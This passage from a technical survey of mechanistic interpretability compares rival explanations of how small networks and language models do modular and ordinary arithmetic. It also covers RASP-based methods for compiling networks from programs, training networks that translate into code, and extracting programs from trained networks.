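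Both methods are described in the same vocabulary of circles, angles and frequencies, so the difference here is in the networks themselves. But 75 per cent is a respectable fit, and a researcher who knew only the clock formula might have accepted it for both networks and attributed the rest to noise.

### Overlapping sets

If the number of hours can be factorised, remainders give another way to find the answer. For 5 + 4 on a six-hour clock, the sum is odd, so the answer is 1, 3 or 5. The sum is also divisible by 3, so the answer is 0 or 3. Only 3 is in both sets. These sets of numbers with a shared remainder are cosets. The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees a single answer whenever the factors have no common divisor other than 1.

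Seven is prime, so it has no useful sets of this kind. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced approximate cosets, which group numbers that are close together once a frequency has rearranged the circle. If we centre each wave on the answer 2, frequency 1 is positive at 1, 2 and 3. Frequency 2 is positive at 2, 5 and 6, and frequency 3 at 0, 2 and 4. Only 2 is in all three sets, and every other number is in exactly one. These three waves gave 2 its score of 3 earlier, so the two vocabularies describe the same calculation here.

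McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers, including the clock and pizza designs. In most settings, replacing first-layer neurons with simple waves did not reduce accuracy. On a clock with 66 hours, the networks tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of hours, as the theory predicted for most designs. The researchers conclude that clock and pizza networks implement one abstract algorithm, just as two programs can run the same search with different data structures.

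The difference between 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 is still there, however. Whether a clock and a pizza count as the same mechanism depends on how much detail the language keeps. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly hypothesizes, in geometric terms, that the networks all compute the same map from a pair of angles to one angle, through different intermediate steps. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) adds detail instead, finding that neurons with the same frequency have symmetrically arranged phases, which cancel out each other's noise.

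The abstract algorithm also requires only several frequencies and neurons whose waves pick out different sets containing the answer. Many methods built from periodic neurons would fit that description, so it is more useful for predicting what networks have in common than for identifying how a particular network works.

### Multiplication in the wrong basis

Modular multiplication is a cleaner example of a vocabulary hiding a mechanism. When researchers applied the Fourier transform used for addition to networks trained on multiplication, the networks seemed to need all frequencies at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that this was an artefact of the transform. With a version designed for multiplication, only a few frequencies remained, and the neurons fell into clear groups.

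Once the numbers are relabelled by their logarithms, the network uses the familiar addition method. On the seven-hour clock, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 before repeating, so 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴. To multiply 5 by 4, we add the exponents on a six-hour clock, because the powers repeat after six steps. That gives 3, and 3³ is 6 on the seven-hour clock. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 20 is two full turns plus 6.

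This result is good evidence that the researchers' choice of waves, rather than anything about the network, made the method look complicated. A flexible enough relabelling could make almost anything look simple, as the theorem about alignment maps showed, but this one comes from the mathematics of the task, not from fitting the network's activations.

### Matrices or cosets for shuffling cards

Clock arithmetic is an example of a group, a set of reversible actions in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single action in the set. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group. Researchers trained small networks to take two of these shuffles and name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

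Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with representations. A representation assigns each shuffle a matrix so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles. For clock arithmetic the matrices are rotations, which makes the method of Nanda and colleagues a special case. In this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For each candidate c, it then multiplies the product by the matrix that undoes c and takes the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest when c has the same effect as a and b together, because the matrix that undoes c then cancels them.

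The evidence looked strong. Traces from two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. The network's internal tables for the shuffles used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly the number the two representations require.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the set-up and reached a different conclusion. Two shuffles in a row move the card in slot 5 to slot 1 if the first moves it to some intermediate slot and the second moves the card in that slot to slot 1. In their account, a neuron gives the five possible intermediate slots the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It adds the value for one shuffle and subtracts the value for the other, so the total is zero exactly when the slots match. The shuffles that move the card in slot 5 to slot 1 form a coset, and 25 such facts about where cards end up are enough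 to identify any shuffle.

Over 99 per cent of neurons across 228 networks showed this kind of grouping to some degree, most of them almost perfectly. On this account, a single neuron confuses some mismatches with matches because it turns negative totals into zero. Replacing that cut-off with the absolute value should remove the confusion. When Stander and colleagues did so, the networks' errors became even smaller, which the matrix account does not predict.

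Much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts because taking the trace and counting shared cosets give the same ranking of answers. If we write a shuffle as a matrix of zeros and ones, its trace is the number of cards that stay where they are. The trace used to test a candidate c is therefore the number of cards that c and the combined shuffle send to the same slot. For the main representation in the five-card networks, the trace is that number minus one, which doesn't change the ranking.

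The accounts still differ on the steps in between. Chughtai and colleagues reported that the network's neurons compute the matrix product. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of this, except for a representation that only records whether a shuffle is odd or even.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, combined the two descriptions. They found that the network learns a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For five cards, the simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space. Each coset is the set of shuffles whose matrices send a given vector to the same place.

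The combined vocabulary also explained a puzzling observation by Chughtai and colleagues. Networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, and counting dimensions could not distinguish the two. In the new account, a complete circuit needs at least one neuron for every pair of vectors. The more common representation needs five vectors and so at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and at least 100 neurons.

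### What a compact proof measures

Wu and colleagues then compared explanations by how much each one helped prove about a network's accuracy. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. The 120 shuffles form 14,400 pairs, and checking them all gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network. A compact proof uses an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation.

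A program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the correct answer's lead in the idealised network, then the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also answer correctly. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs for which this holds. The guarantee remains valid even if the explanation is wrong, because a bad explanation makes the possible difference larger and the guarantee weaker.

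In the new account, the idealised network treats all 14,400 pairs in the same way, so checking one is enough. The team tested 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not given |
| Combined explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent, but it was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for most of the rest. Forty-five of the networks did not fit the explanation, for example because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. For the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent.

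These proofs add evidence that the earlier interventions could not provide. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset method as described, and the results still seemed to support that method. A compact proof also accounts for computing time, which a penalty on description length alone would not.

A score of zero is weaker evidence, because somebody has to turn an informal explanation into a program, and the program has to use worst-case assumptions for anything the explanation leaves out. The coset account specifies when a neuron's total should be zero but leaves many of the other values open. Wu and colleagues accept that the account's observations are correct and that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. The zero shows that their version of the account was incomplete, but networks may still use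 cosets.

### Three accounts of addition in language models

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers from 0 to 99. It found that the models represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 encodes the last digit, and the one with period 2 encodes whether the number is odd.

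To test this, they ran GPT-J, an open language model, on one sum and replaced its activations for the first number with a helix fitted to another number. The score of the new correct answer rose by 8.34 when they copied the full activations, by 7.21 with the helix, and by 6.13 with a standard statistical summary of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

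Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models rotate the helices that represent numbers, as in the clock method. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers together, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so their evidence for the rotation itself is weaker than their evidence for its inputs and result.

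In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked at individual neurons and found what they called a "bag of heuristics". One neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, while others respond when a number is even or leaves a particular remainder when divided. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of suitable answers, and together they usually favour the right one.

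About 200 neurons per layer were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues defined types of heuristic by looking at activation patterns, and an automatic procedure then matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the relevant problems by 29 points on average, from about 95 per cent. This shows that the neurons matter for the problems their labels suggest, but not that the labels are the best ones, and the researchers acknowledge that they imposed human categories. Because they labelled each neuron separately, they were also unlikely to notice a circle that many neurons produce together.

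The third account, from Anthropic, is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs. The method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, first replaces the model's MLP layers with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, whose units are learned features. For a chosen prompt, the graph then shows which features were active and how they influenced one another and the answer. For addition, the graphs contained features that work like entries in a lookup table. For example, one feature responds when the inputs end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

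An attribution graph can reveal a feature nobody had thought to look for, but it describes one prompt at a time. It also traces a replacement model, which may not compute the answer as the original does. The method favours features that are rarely active, such as a lookup entry that is active for very few combinations of digits, over a wave with period 10, which is nonzero for most digits. If a model used smooth waves, the method might still divide them into lookup entries.

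These descriptions can apply to the same neuron. Suppose a neuron adds two waves with period 10, one that peaks when the first number ends in 6 and another that peaks when the second ends in 9. For 36 + 59, both waves equal 1 and the total is 2. If either last digit is different, the total is at most 1.81. With a threshold of 1.9, the neuron responds only when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9. It reads from two helices, implements a simple heuristic and acts as an entry in a lookup table.

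The two papers disagree in substance about how such neurons work together. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a sequence of steps that builds one representation of the sum, while Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules. Nikankin and colleagues still accept the waves as part of a larger mechanism.

### Fourteen months and 28 neurons

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) came closest to reconciling these accounts in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary addition, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it arranges the months in a circle and could plausibly have found the answer by moving six places round it.

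The researchers used distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations, to find where this happens. They then copied the part of the activations that represents the result from one kind of question into another. Copying it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying it from months into addition produced the expected number in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Even when the model gave the wrong month, it had often calculated the right sum.

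The computation happens mostly in layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons that the model uses for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The neurons form separate groups, and each group computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. So individual neurons respond to simple patterns, as in the bag-of-heuristics account, and together they produce the waves described in the helix account.

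This reconciliation covers one layer of one model. The researchers had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal to steer the model's answers, which suggests that other parts of the model also contribute. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) links these findings to the small networks trained on clock arithmetic, but cautions against speaking of "the" addition circuit.

The circle of months also shows the risk of choosing a vocabulary based on what is easy to decode. The circle was clear where the model read the month's name, but at the position where it computed the answer, the circle appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition was done. A researcher looking only for circles could easily have mistaken this one for the mechanism.

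### What each comparison kept the same

Rival explanations are good evidence about the effect of vocabulary only if the researchers studied the same networks on the same inputs with the same tests. Most of these comparisons changed something besides the vocabulary.

| Comparison | Networks | Inputs | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock and pizza, in Zhong and colleagues | different attention | same | same |
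| Rotation and approximate cosets, in Nanda and colleagues and McCracken and colleagues | trained separately, more designs in the later work | more clock sizes in the later work | different |
| Two kinds of wave, in *The Discrete-Log Clock* | same | same | same measure of sparsity |
| Matrices and cosets, in Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues | same design, trained separately | same | partly different |
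| Cosets and the combined account, in Wu and colleagues | same 100 networks | same | same kind of proof |
| Helices, heuristics and lookup features | two models shared by the first two accounts, another model for the third | different ranges and operations | different |

The strongest evidence that vocabulary influences findings therefore comes from modular multiplication, where changing the basis revealed a structure, and from the compact proofs, where a richer description of the same networks supported guarantees that the coset description could not.

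The evidence from language models is much less clear. Kantamneni and Tegmark focused on sums below 200 in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Nikankin and colleagues studied the same two models but focused on four operations with numbers up to about 1,000. Anthropic's graphs came from a different model. A better comparison would apply all three methods to one model and choose problems on which their predictions differ. For example, 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both have sums ending in 5, so a neuron that tracks the last digit of the sum should respond to both, while a lookup entry for 6 and 9 should not respond to 7 + 8.

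## Networks built or trained to fit a program language

Competing explanations of a trained network are hard to judge partly because nobody knows its mechanism in advance. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing an explanation language first and then making a network that fits it. They either write a program and convert it into weights, or train a network under constraints that guarantee its weights can be translated directly into code. Most of this work uses some version of RASP.

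### A histogram in RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value per position. For the input "hello", `tokens` is [h, e, l, l, o] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. Element-wise operations work on each position separately, as an MLP block does, so `indices + 1` is [1, 2, 3, 4, 5].

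Information moves between positions in two steps, which together correspond to an attention head. First, `select` compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition. Then `aggregate` gives each position the average of the values at the positions selected for it.

A histogram program replaces each letter with the number of times it occurs. In RASP it takes one line:

`selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, ==))`

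Each position selects every position with the same letter, and `selector_width` counts the selections.

| Letter | h | e | l | l | o | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| e | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| l | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| l | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An attention head cannot count directly, because it averages the values it selects, and the average of two ones is the same as the average of a hundred. The usual solution is to put a marker at the start of the input and have every position select it along with the tokens being counted. The head then averages a sequence that is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. In a word with two "l"s, each "l" selects the marker and both "l"s, so its average is 1/3. An MLP block inverts this to get 3 and subtracts 1 for the marker, leaving 2. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context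 Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes a similar way to find the length of a five-letter string, where the average is 0.2 and its inverse is 5.

### What the dialects leave out

RASP simplifies attention. A real attention head uses softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to one, so it can favour one position slightly over another. RASP either selects a position or doesn't, and it gives all selected positions equal weight. To express their best program for Dyck-2, the task of checking whether two kinds of bracket are correctly nested, Weiss and colleagues had to add an operation that picks the highest-scoring position. Some later dialects use hard attention, in which each position reads from exactly one position.

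These dialects serve different purposes. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) includes only what it can efficiently compile into weights. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses RASP-L, which suits language models because each position can select only itself and earlier positions. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) and *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) use operations that a network can learn and that researchers can then convert into code.

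| Dialect | How a position combines what it selects | How it counts | What is missing or awkward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASP | averages | width of a selection | graded attention scores |
| Tracr | averages numbers, copies categories | width of a selection | combining two selections with "or", shifting probabilities |
| RASP-L | takes a mean or maximum | width of a selection | using later positions |
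| Transformer Programs | copies from one position or adds up numbers | built-in sum | selecting everything "less than" a value |
| Discrete Transformer | copies one number | arithmetic, a step at a time | combining many positions at once |

### Compiling programs into weights

Tracr is a compiler that turns each RASP operation into a part of a transformer. Element-wise operations become MLP blocks, and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of every other variable, so variables never overlap. For example, one program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its network has a 14-dimensional residual stream, with 12 dimensions for the input, one for whether the current token is "x", and one for the fraction.

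A researcher can run an interpretability method on a network compiled from a program and compare the result with that program. Researchers have used Tracr to test an automatic circuit-finding method this way. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success as a "minimum bar" because compiled networks are unusually easy to interpret. A method might work on them only because each variable has its own dimensions.

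They also tried to make the compiled networks more realistic by training a matrix that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. All the other weights stayed fixed, and the training penalised any change in the layers' outputs. The network for fractions still worked with six dimensions. A network for sorting also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. Even this small amount of training, designed to preserve the program, seemed to change how the sorting network represented each token's destination, from a separate dimension for every possible position to a single number.

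### Recovering the program

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them into transformer weights with Tracr, and trained a separate transformer to recover the programs from the weights. On new examples, 26 per cent of its programs were identical to the originals, and 73 per cent computed the same function as the originals.

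Much of the gap between these figures comes from programs that are written differently but have the same outputs. In one case, the original and recovered programs differed only in that one took the absolute value of a count and the other replaced negative counts with zero. Counts are never negative, so the outputs were the same. So a network's behaviour may not determine a single program, even when the network fits the language perfectly.

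The programs had only 5 to 12 lines, and the decompiler had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiled. Compiled weights are also mostly zeros, unlike the dense weights that ordinary training produces. Thurnherr and Riesen therefore present the method as a first step that is not yet practical for real models.

Known programs can also help calibrate a test that compares networks without naming their algorithms. Sun and Toneva hand-coded six algorithms for checking permutations in RASP, so they knew which networks should match. They also applied the test to GPT-2 and Pythia models doing indirect object identification, where earlier studies had reported different circuits in the two families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and the researchers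 could not explain why. The expected answer for this task also came from the earlier circuit studies, which are less certain than a program someone wrote.

### Training networks that translate into code

Friedman and colleagues designed Transformer Programs so that networks could learn their own programs. The residual stream is made of named variables, and each component reads a few variables and writes a new one. Some attention heads copy a value from a single position, while others add up numbers, which makes counting easy. Each MLP block is a lookup table with two inputs.

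Training by small adjustments is difficult when a component has to select one variable from several. The network therefore starts with blends of the options, and the researchers lower a setting called the temperature during training until each blend is close to a single option. They then keep the most likely options and convert the network into Python.

The networks were trained on seven tasks, with inputs of up to 8 tokens, or 16 for the bracket tasks. A second experiment removed the numerical variables that make counting easy.

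| Task | Token accuracy | Accuracy without numerical variables | Lines of code after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | 99.79% | 99.75% | 713 |
| Histogram | 100% | 83.20% | 160 |
| Count the distinct tokens that are equally frequent | 98.40% | 55.89% | 423 |
| Sort | 99.83% | 99.99% | 635 |
| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.69% | 64.13% | 666 |
| Check one kind of bracket | 99.30% | 99.43% | 892 |
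| Check two kinds of bracket | 99.09% | 99.17% | 733 |

Removing the numerical variables hurt the three tasks that depend most on counting. It did not hurt the bracket tasks, although a person would naturally solve them by counting unmatched brackets. Weiss and colleagues cite an earlier proof that transformers with hard attention can't check two kinds of bracket in general. The version without numerical variables uses only hard attention, so its score of 99.17 per cent must come from a method that works on most short strings and would fail on longer ones.

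The programs are long partly because the dialect has few general relations. To copy the previous token, a program needs a separate rule for each position, so that position 3 reads position 2, position 4 reads position 3, and so on. "Less than" is even harder to express, because each value can match only one other value. The researchers tried allowing several matches and got similar accuracy, but the programs were harder to understand. Library learning might shorten some of the code by turning repeated fragments into new primitives.

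Training can fail to find a program even when the language has the primitives it needs. Reversing a sequence, for example, requires only two layers with one attention head each, and the dialect can express this solution. Yet on sequences of up to 16 tokens, three training runs reached only about 24 per cent accuracy. When the researchers set the attention patterns and chose the MLP's inputs by hand, the runs reached 99.9, 99.9 and 80.8 per cent.

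### What the code revealed about its errors

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, retested Transformer Programs and counted an answer as correct only if every token in it was right. Their best baseline program for ranking tokens by frequency got 82.89 per cent of tokens right but only 16.45 per cent of whole answers.

Their histogram program scored perfectly on the test sample, but it answered "six" when given seven copies of the same number. The code showed that it had counted to seven correctly but had no output label for seven, because seven was never the correct answer in the training examples. A similar program was wrong on only 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, so a random sample could easily miss the problem. After the researchers added training examples with larger counts, all five retrained networks were correct on every input.

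Readable code helped to find and fix an error here, but a histogram is a simple task. The frequency-ranking programs had over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could trace why a program gave a particular wrong answer, but they did not recover the whole algorithm. Their hand-written solution needed an enormous lookup table to settle ties, because an attention head in this dialect could not check whether one position came before another.

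Converting a network to discrete choices could also reduce its accuracy. At one point in training, a network still using blends got 90.50 per cent of addition problems right, but the program extracted from it got only 14.16 per cent right. The network's accuracy depended on blends that the program language could not preserve.

### The Discrete Transformer

Zhang and colleagues aimed for shorter programs that use general formulas instead of lookup tables. Each variable in their Discrete Transformer is a single number at each position. An attention head copies one number from one position, and a small MLP usually takes two numbers and returns one. The network adds each result to its list of variables, and the final answer is a weighted sum of those variables. As in Transformer Programs, a falling temperature turns blended choices into discrete ones.

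After training, the researchers check each attention head for two patterns. A head with a fixed offset always reads from the same distance back, such as one position earlier. A head with a windowed extremum reads the largest or smallest value among the last few positions.

For each small MLP, the researchers collect example inputs and outputs and use symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fits them. Their software, PySR, mutates and recombines candidate formulas until it finds a good one. The researchers then work backwards from the output, replacing each variable with its formula or attention pattern.

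One task was to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits was 1. A head fetched the previous bit, y, and an MLP combined it with the current bit, x, in a formula close to

3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61.

The output layer multiplied this by −0.56 and added 0.17x and 0.17y. Expanding and rounding gives x + y − 2xy, which equals 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match, so the program is correct.

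The extracted programs had a reported accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Their errors were small on five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks, could not handle. The clearest failures were in dividing a binary number by three (0.67 accuracy) and simulating magnetic motion (0.02). The networks had large training errors on both tasks, so the extraction probably did not cause these failures.

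The researchers had excluded tasks that they couldn't express with PySR's standard operations, such as recognising palindromes, so the success rate applies only to tasks that already suited the language. Even on those tasks, success can depend on the number of inputs to each MLP. A two-layer network failed to tell whether the last three bits contained an odd number of ones when its MLPs took two inputs, but succeeded when they took three. In principle, two layers of two-input MLPs could do this by combining two bits and then combining the result with the third, so training is again a likely reason for the failure.

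### Formulas that fit without matching the mechanism

Symbolic regression matches an MLP's outputs, but the formula may describe a different calculation from the one inside. For the logical operation AND, the extracted program includes

0.19 × (3.28(x − 0.49)/(y − 0.52) − 3.06).

Together with the rest of the program, this gives the right answer for all four pairs of bits. But an MLP has no step that divides one input by another. Many formulas fit the same four points, and one that multiplies x and y could also fit them. The program correctly describes what the MLP outputs on bits, but it is a poor guide to how the MLP works or what it would do with a value such as 0.52.

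The attention patterns can also be narrower than they look. In the program for running totals, one head reads the number nine places back, which works because every training list had ten numbers followed by the ten totals. With a list of twelve, the head would have to read eleven places back. "The next number in the list" would describe the task more generally, but the extraction method could express the pattern only as a fixed offset, and the network may have learned nothing more general.

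### Changing the architecture changes the program

Zhang and colleagues could also steer the network towards different programs for the same task. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally started with the previous number and used an MLP to add the difference if the current number was larger. When the researchers removed the MLPs, an attention head learned to copy the largest value in a window of two.

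In a second task, simulating a spring, the network normally calculated each output y from the two previous outputs and the current input x:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ.

When the researchers hid the two previous outputs, it learned

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁.

The two rules are equivalent. The first rule gives yₜ₋₁ = yₜ₋₂ − yₜ₋₃ + xₜ₋₁, and substituting this back into the first rule gives the second.

These experiments are strong evidence that a language built into the architecture influences which mechanism a network learns. The researchers trained new networks, and the programs changed because the networks changed, whereas in the disputes over arithmetic, researchers described existing networks in different vocabularies.

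The length of the program also depends on the architecture. With four layers, four heads per layer and four MLPs per layer, the program for adding the last two numbers had 78 lines, because several parts did the same job. A penalty on unnecessary output weights reduced it to 22 lines with little error. The extra lines described real parts of the network, but nobody would need them to understand how it adds the numbers.

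### Attention heads that match neither pattern

Some heads in the Discrete Transformer matched neither a fixed offset nor a windowed extremum. Zhang and colleagues describe these as noise or redundant parts that do not affect the final program. One head in the AND network, for example, had a disordered attention pattern, but it can reasonably be ignored because neither later components nor the final answer used its output.

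When an attention head matches no primitive in the vocabulary, it matters whether the network uses that head. Researchers can safely leave out a head that the network doesn't use, but an unmatched head that it does use suggests that the vocabulary is missing a primitive. In earlier work on GPT-2, for example, a vocabulary of four attention patterns missed three heads that other researchers had already identified as part of a circuit.

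The Discrete Transformer's vocabulary was also incomplete for some tasks. For looking up a value by its key, the researchers added a pattern for heads that find an equal key. For a running average, they kept soft attention and added averaging as an operation. Both extracted programs then had very small errors. Extending the vocabulary was easy because the researchers had designed the tasks and knew which operation was missing. With an ordinary language model, they would first have to work out what a head that fit no existing pattern was doing.

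### Ordinary transformers on the same tasks

Researchers can use constrained networks to test whether an extraction method works when the network fits the language. The results don't show that ordinary networks work the same way, because the constraints remove much of what makes ordinary networks hard to interpret, such as overlapping variables and attention spread over many positions.

The constraints can also affect performance, though the effect varies by task. In the hardest setting Friedman and colleagues tested, standard transformers were more than 50 percentage points more accurate than Transformer Programs. But Transformer Programs were better at finding names in news articles, scoring 76.1 compared with 70.5 for standard transformers. Even if the two kinds of network performed similarly, that would not be evidence that they use similar mechanisms.

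Weiss and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training ordinary transformers on eight tasks for which they had RASP programs. The best networks scored between 96 and 100 per cent, but only the one for histograms with a start marker had attention patterns that fully matched its program. The network for reversing a sequence matched its program in the second layer but seemed to find the sequence's length differently.

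The difference was larger for sorting, where the RASP program used two layers but a one-layer transformer could do the task just as well. The transformer seemed to count how often each letter occurred and work out the answer from the totals. For "hello", the counts are one e, one h, two l's and one o, so the third and fourth letters of the sorted string must both be "l". This works because the alphabet is small. Both methods can be written in RASP, so the difference arose because the researchers had thought of another program, not because of a limit in the language.

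Weiss and colleagues also trained networks to copy their programs' attention patterns while learning the tasks. The networks learned similar patterns and scored over 99 per cent on all three tasks tested, including sorting. Ordinary transformers can therefore run these programs, but they may not learn them without this extra training. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) instead starts with ordinarily trained transformers and then looks for a program.

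## Programs extracted from ordinarily trained networks

Researchers could turn Transformer Programs and the Discrete Transformer into code because they had designed those networks for that purpose. An ordinary network is harder to translate because it may not run a program that the chosen language can express. When extraction fails, the researcher has to work out whether the network has no simple program or the method missed it.

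### Reading states as bits and integers

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to extract programs from recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The paper's method, MIPS, treats the network as a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of states and a table giving the next state for each current state and input. MIPS tries to give the states meaningful labels and then replace the table with formulas.

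One network learned to add two binary numbers, receiving one digit of each at every step. Its hidden states formed four tight clusters, so MIPS labelled them with two bits. There are 24 ways to assign the labels, and MIPS kept the one that gave the shortest program. If c and d are the new digits and b is the old carry, the program computes

digit = b XOR c XOR d, and carry = (b + c + d > 1).

This is ordinary column addition. MIPS tries an OR of ANDs and, when the order of the inputs doesn't matter, a formula that counts the ones. Counting keeps the carry formula short.

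Other networks store whole numbers as points on an evenly spaced grid. If the hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the points can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS then looks for a formula relating these integers. It tries a linear formula first. If that fails, it tries every formula of up to six symbols built from ten operations, such as adding one, taking an absolute value, multiplying and taking a remainder.

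The choice of coordinates also affects how easy an extracted program is to understand. For a network that adds the last five numbers, MIPS first produced a correct but hard-to-understand program, with five intertwined variables and constants such as 198 and 483. After an automatic change of coordinates, the five variables held the last five numbers, and the output was their sum.

### The thirty tasks that MIPS missed

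MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the 30 failures came from the extraction.

The MIPS paper attributes some of the method's failures to the assumption that network states are discrete. Networks that reported the most frequent digit so far used continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot represent as bits or integers. Another network computed the absolute value of the current number minus that of the previous one. Its states were close to a grid, but noise put a few wrong integers in the table that MIPS extracted. No exact formula fitted the table, although a person could still see the rule in it.

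Michaud and colleagues don't give a cause for every failure, but their method suggests some. MIPS didn't find a program for the running maximum, and its operations include neither taking the larger of two numbers nor division. The usual way to build a maximum from an absolute value, (a + b + |a − b|)/2, needs division and exceeds the six-symbol limit.

MIPS probably failed to find the parity of the last four bits (whether they contain an odd number of ones) because the search was too large. A network for this task needs 16 states, and there are about 21 trillion ways to label them with four bits. The three-bit version, which MIPS solved, has eight states and only 40,320 labellings. A missing operation can't explain the failure, because an OR of ANDs can express any table of bits.

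A network's number of states can also be a poor fit for the language. MIPS can extract bits only when the number of clusters is a power of two, but a network needs to distinguish only six situations to report whether the last three bits alternate. If the network had six clusters, that could explain why MIPS failed on this task, which sounds easier than several it solved.

### Rewriting a transformer exactly

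*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, by Xinting Huang, Aleksandra Bakalova and colleagues, rewrites the whole transformer as a program instead of guessing a form for the hidden states, and then deletes as much of the program as possible. The transformers are small but otherwise ordinary, with the soft attention that Zhang and colleagues removed from their Discrete Transformer.

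The target language, D-RASP, starts with two variables. At each position, `token` is a vector with a 1 in the place for the current token and 0 everywhere else, and `pos` does the same for the position. The `select` operation gives every pair of positions a score,

score(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s),

where i is the position doing the reading, s is the position it might read from, and A is a matrix. When q and k each contain a single 1, the formula just looks up one entry of A, so A is a table of how strongly each token or position attends to each other one. The `aggregate` and element-wise operations work as in RASP, except that `aggregate` uses softmax weights. A new operation, `project`, converts a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

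The translation relies on the fact that layers only add to the residual stream. At the first layer, the stream is the sum of a token part t and a position part p. An attention score multiplies one such sum by another, so it splits into four products:

(t + p)(t′ + p′) = tt′ + tp′ + pt′ + pp′.

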